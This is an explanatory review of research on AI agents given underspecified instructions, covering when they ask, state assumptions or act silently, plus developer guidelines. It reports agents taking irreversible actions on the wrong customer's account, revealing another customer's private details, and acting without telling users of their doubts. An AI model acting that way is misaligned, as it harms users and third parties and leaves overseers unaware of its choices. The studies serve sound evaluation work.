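An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, and it may take many after a single instruction. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. The chatbot did what the customer said, but the instruction was underspecified, meaning it had more than one reasonable reading, and the chatbot picked the wrong one.

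A misreading does more damage when an agent makes it than when a search engine does, because the agent may build a long report or a whole program on the mistake, while the search engine returns one bad page of results. Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that a small early error, such as misinterpreting an ambiguous request, can carry through every later step and end in a confident but wrong result.

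Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, with most agents taking none and a few taking many.

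### Research agents with missing details

The most detailed evidence on underspecified instructions comes from research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were happy with the answers. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of these first questions, 45% lacked part of the scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as a comparison the user wanted.

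Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three standard benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. They gave the complete and shortened questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch (another specialized agent), and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. A separate model graded every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for complete questions and for those missing all three kinds of detail.

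| Benchmark | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.39 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered most scores significantly. Missing preferences usually did less harm.

When Wen and colleagues removed everything, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims did not change by a statistically significant amount. It went from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4. A user who checked the sources would get no warning that the report had answered a different question. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in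 the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

That answer may have been a good one to the shorter question. It scored low because it was graded against what the user needed, which the agent could have learned only by asking. Agents sometimes guess correctly without asking. When "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" in a question, DR Tulu still discussed both substances and scored higher than before.

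When details were missing from the question, the agents' searches contained fewer of the user's words and more terms that appeared in neither the question nor any document the agents had found. Those terms probably came from the model's training, with the agents filling the gap from prior expectations, much as a spelling corrector does with a rare name. The agents also switched more often between aspects of a topic and found more new documents, but their later searches made no greater use of those documents.

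### Does stating an assumption help?

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it or proceed on an assumption that it states in its answer. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses this way. The results below are for the fully stripped questions, and the ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
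| GPT-5.4 | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Saying nothing was by far the most common response. The four conditions left out scope, terms, preferences, or all three. In three of them, runs in which an agent stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the agents noticed the harder gaps. An agent may overlook a mild omission and still guess correctly, whereas an omission it notices may leave real doubt about what the user wants.

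If this explanation is right, agents should state assumptions more often when the missing details matter more. The paper's figures only partly support this. On ScholarQA-Bench, removing preferences from the questions did no measurable harm, while fully stripping them lowered scores by about a third. Yet DR Tulu stated an assumption for 18% of the questions without preferences and only 13% of the fully stripped ones. On DeepResearch Bench, the rate rose from 38% to 51%, as the explanation predicts. GPT-5.4's results also fit the explanation fairly well if asking a question counts as noticing a gap. On ResearchQA, it noticed 9% of the gaps when only preferences were missing and 26% when everything was.

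The mix of benchmarks probably doesn't explain this result. The agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench, where scores on fully stripped questions fell by 40–45%, compared with 60–65% on ResearchQA. This difference alone should have made the runs with stated assumptions look better.

Another possibility is that agents weaken their answers by trying to cover several readings. One question was about the nets that *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus, uses to trap prey. When "a fungus" replaced the name, DR Tulu said it would consider two kinds of fungal structure and divided its answer between them. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same question many times and randomly telling it either to choose one reading and name it or to choose one without mentioning it.

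The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, that the user can see when it is wrong. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, the average harm from a mistake is equivalent to 11.6 clicks if the system discloses its reading and 45.5 if it doesn't, so disclosed readings could be wrong almost four times as often without doing more harm. But redoing a research report takes more effort than clicking a link. If redoing it takes as much effort as 20 clicks in both cases, the averages become 26 and 47, and the ratio between them falls below two. The result therefore favours asking before the agent starts a long piece of work, but it isn't a reason to hide assumptions.

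### Recognizing a gap without asking about it

Agents that don't ask for clarification might have missed an ambiguity, or they might have noticed it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When Su and Cardie asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly labelled about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were told to answer the questions instead, even the one that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

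Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, so it is generous to say they knew which questions were ambiguous. Answering without asking is sometimes reasonable, since a model can list three actresses in less time than it takes to ask which film the user meant. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were old by 2026.

Sikes and Sreedharan got a similar result with newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They gave the models planning problems in which a person had stated only some of their goals, and asked the models to list all of them. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt called for one. Having the models question a simulated user first raised accuracy substantially in some types of problem. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task also rarely asked about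 ambiguous wording. They preferred to act on an assumption, even though the ambiguity sometimes caused trouble later.

Programming agents solve fewer problems when information is missing, but they can recover some of the loss by asking questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real software problems and removed much of the detail from their descriptions. An agent received the full description, the shortened one, or the shortened one with instructions to question a simulated user who knew the rest. Asking questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% relative to the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Real users would probably be less helpful, since the simulated one answered promptly and could also say which files needed changing.

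Those agents could not choose whether to ask. In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and shortened descriptions and let the agents decide. In the neutral prompt, the researchers told the agents they could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong prompt, that asking was critical to success. In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened descriptions where the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full descriptions where it did.

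| Model | Neutral prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% missed, 8% needless | 18% missed, 3% needless |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% missed, 0% needless | 66% missed, 6% needless |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% missed, 30% needless | 94% missed, 4% needless |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% missed, 46% needless | 6% missed, 93% needless |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% missed, 0% needless | 100% missed, 0% needless |

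The strong prompt made Llama ask about almost everything, made DeepSeek ask less, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became good at telling the two kinds of description apart. All of these models are now well behind the best, but the results are a reason not to rely on one sentence in a prompt to make an agent ask at the right times.

The agents also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked about behaviour that only the user could describe. It used about four questions per problem, while Qwen used six and learned only slightly more. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a person reporting a fault wouldn't know.

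Questions seem to work best before the agent starts the work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested two models that built software for simulated clients, either asking all their questions before writing any code or asking as they went along. With one model, 30 projects succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. Agents that asked later had trouble working the answers into code they had already written.

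### Asking when the answer is informative

An agent that asks about everything is little better than one that never asks, so researchers have looked for ways to select questions. One way is to compare several attempts at the task. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks when programs written for the same request behave differently, but according to *CONTRA* (2026) it asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* filters these out. With all four agents tested, including GPT-5.5, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods.

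Matsnev separates two kinds of doubt that a single confidence figure combines. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has many similar ones, or because the user never mentioned a size or colour. A question is needed only in the second case. Matsnev's agent reports its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request as separate numbers, and asks when the uncertainty passes a threshold. It was tested on household tasks, half of them underspecified, using a combined measure of whether it asked when needed and avoided asking when not. It scored 36% higher than the better of two earlier methods.

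In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) judge a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. If two goals are equally likely, an answer that identifies the right one provides one bit of information. If one goal has a probability of 99%, the same answer provides only 0.08 bits on average.

An agent can't calculate this for every question it might ask and every reply it might get. Deng and colleagues instead trained a small language model, the clarifier, to propose questions, and rewarded it according to how much each reply helped:

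reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

P is the probability that the clarifier assigns to a written description of the user's true goal, and L is the length of that description. The reward is positive if the reply raises P and negative if it lowers P. Asking nothing earns zero, so the clarifier learns to ask only when a question is likely to help. The simulated user in training gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the clarifier could have earned rewards with vague ones.

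Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It asked roughly 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. The paper reports that the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points, but its figures for the individual agents average to a gain of 3.4 points. A larger model without the clarifier's training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly. The size of the benefit is uncertain because most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where it amounted to fewer than three extra successes per agent out of 50.

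The method rewards information regardless of its importance, so a reply that reveals a preferred seat can earn as much as one that reveals which of two bookings to cancel. The reward includes no explicit penalty for taking up the user's time. The clarifier acts only after the agent has used a tool, which is fine if the tool was a search that found two bookings, but too late if the tool has already cancelled one.

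### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, based on presuppositions, the things a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the name. Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if it has dealt with every such claim in one of these ways:

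- It has seen that the claim is true, for instance because a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- It has asked the user about the claim, and the reply supports the action.
- It tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Because the rule contains no probabilities, an agent that can't check the claim has to ask before taking an irreversible action, even if a second Sophia Silva is very unlikely.

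To see how agents behave without such a rule, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests of this kind, all involving irreversible actions, and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What exists and what the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
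| One match, listed | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only the first listed | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, the first listed with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two matches, both listed | 20% | 0% |

Many earlier agents went ahead even when the search results indicated that there were two matches. The newest models always looked up the second record and then stopped. But when a second match existed and the results didn't indicate it, they acted about as often as when there was only one. Improving the model can't fully fix this, because the agent sees the same thing in both cases. Unless some other detail reveals the second record, an agent can avoid the mistake only by asking every time or using a better search tool.

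A user's false claim can make an agent less or more likely to act when it shouldn't. When the user asked for a folder to be deleted and the folder's record showed one item, the earlier agents that usually acted on true claims went ahead in 67% of runs. If the user added "It is empty", they went ahead in 28%. But adding "There is only one" to a request like the one about the reservation made them more likely to act when there were two, raising the rate from 65% to 78%. Earlier agents seem to have checked claims about the record in front of them and trusted the user about any others.

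Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard customer-service test. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Listing both customers greatly reduced unannounced mistakes, but the agents revealed the other customer's private details in 30–39% of conversations. The best tool required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. By design, this prevented both problems for a truthful user, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% without the second customer.

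*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) further supports the standard's first condition, looking. It added a second agent that checks the surroundings before every action that changes something. For example, an agent asked to order the items on an emailed checklist might buy everything in the shopping cart, including three things left over from earlier browsing. The checker looks in the cart first. On difficult tasks involving several apps, adding the checker raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Of 30 sampled failures by the unassisted agent on these apps, 11 happened because it had never looked up the necessary information, and 10 because it had ignored information it already had. In cases like these, the agent didn't need to ask the user anything.

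Disclosure, the third condition, works less well in practice. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the original, agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two matches, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, and a user who isn't told is unlikely to undo the action.

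### Where the two rules conflict

Under the information-gain method, an assistant doesn't ask when the chance of a clash is tiny. The look-or-ask standard doesn't take that chance into account, while Horvitz's approach would weigh it together with the harm. Suppose a lookup shows only the first match, and one request in 10,000 would lead to an irreversible change to the wrong person's account, a harm equivalent to 5,000 clicks. Acting without asking then causes an average harm of 0.5 clicks per request. If a question is as much trouble as one click, asking every time causes twice as much trouble as it prevents. The look-or-ask standard would still require asking, so 10,000 users would have to answer a question to prevent one mistake.

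A good argument for the stricter rule is that some users save a click while other people lose their bookings. The other Sophia Silva never spoke to the agent or agreed to that trade-off. The calculation also depends on how often names clash, which the agent probably doesn't know if its tool hides the second record. An overconfident agent would fail to ask when the question was most needed.

But a rule that requires too many questions can defeat its purpose, as it did when testers approved dangerous commands after dozens of routine prompts. It is also hard to say where a request's presuppositions end. A request to cancel a flight presupposes that the passenger still has time to book another and that the user knows about any fee. An agent can't check or ask about every presupposition, so someone has to decide which ones count. That decision would probably depend on judgments about likelihood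 and harm, which the standard was meant to exclude.

Better tools would remove much of the conflict. If searches always listed or counted every match, the agent could check for itself and would need to ask only when there was more than one match. For reversible actions, the standard already allows the agent to act and tell the user. The rules would then conflict mainly over irreversible actions that depend on something only the user knows. The stricter rule seems right when a mistake would seriously harm someone else, while weighing the downsides seems reasonable when the harm is small and falls on the user.

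An agent can also use both, applying the look-or-ask standard to decide whether it may act and information gain to choose its question. If the user doesn't know that there are two accounts, asking "What is your street address?" will identify the right one, but asking "Are you sure?" won't. In the customer-service test, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed a reply that couldn't have distinguished the accounts, and none followed a reply that could have.

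### How often deployed agents ask

Outside the laboratory, the best public data come from programming agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does after one message). Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46%.

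Users may push back even when an agent understood their request, because the code it wrote doesn't work. Baumann and colleagues also relied on a language model to classify the messages. Even so, users corrected or stopped the agent about 16 times as often as it asked them a question.

Anthropic's own study of 500,000 sessions found the opposite on complex tasks, where Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for the agent's stops is much lower than Anthropic's, but they don't explain the difference. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also count different things as a request for clarification. In Anthropic's study, 21% of stops were to collect test results and 12% were to request passwords or access, which have little to do with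 interpreting an instruction. Another 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions happened because the user had changed the requirements. Many users were therefore providing information that the agent could have asked for, although it may not have detected that the information was missing.

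People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and intervening. This can work well if the user can see and reverse a mistake, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

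### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should handle unclear instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, tells models to follow instructions as stated and to consider the underlying goals where the instructions don't cover a situation. Under the Spec, a model should normally attempt the task, state any assumption that isn't trivial and mention what further information would help. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Before taking actions with significant side effects, it should try to make sure the user knows about them and approves.

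Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also says Claude should avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a reply, such as making its choices clear and reversible, but take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks.

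OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree. Both prefer that an assistant weigh the downsides of each option rather than always having to look for more information or ask, though both are stricter when the possible damage is greater. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stating assumptions, which it treats as the normal way to proceed under moderate doubt, while Anthropic says more about how far to read beyond the words of a request.

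The Model Spec and Claude's constitution also both say that an assistant should disclose when it departs from an instruction. The Model Spec tells models to make clear any way a response may not comply with the user's request. The constitution says that Claude may decline all or part of a task, but shouldn't deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise. Under either rule, an assistant that won't draw a famous athlete should say so instead of silently drawing someone else.

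A model can follow these rules only when it detects that it has departed from the request or chosen between readings. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the agents usually showed no sign of detecting that details were missing.
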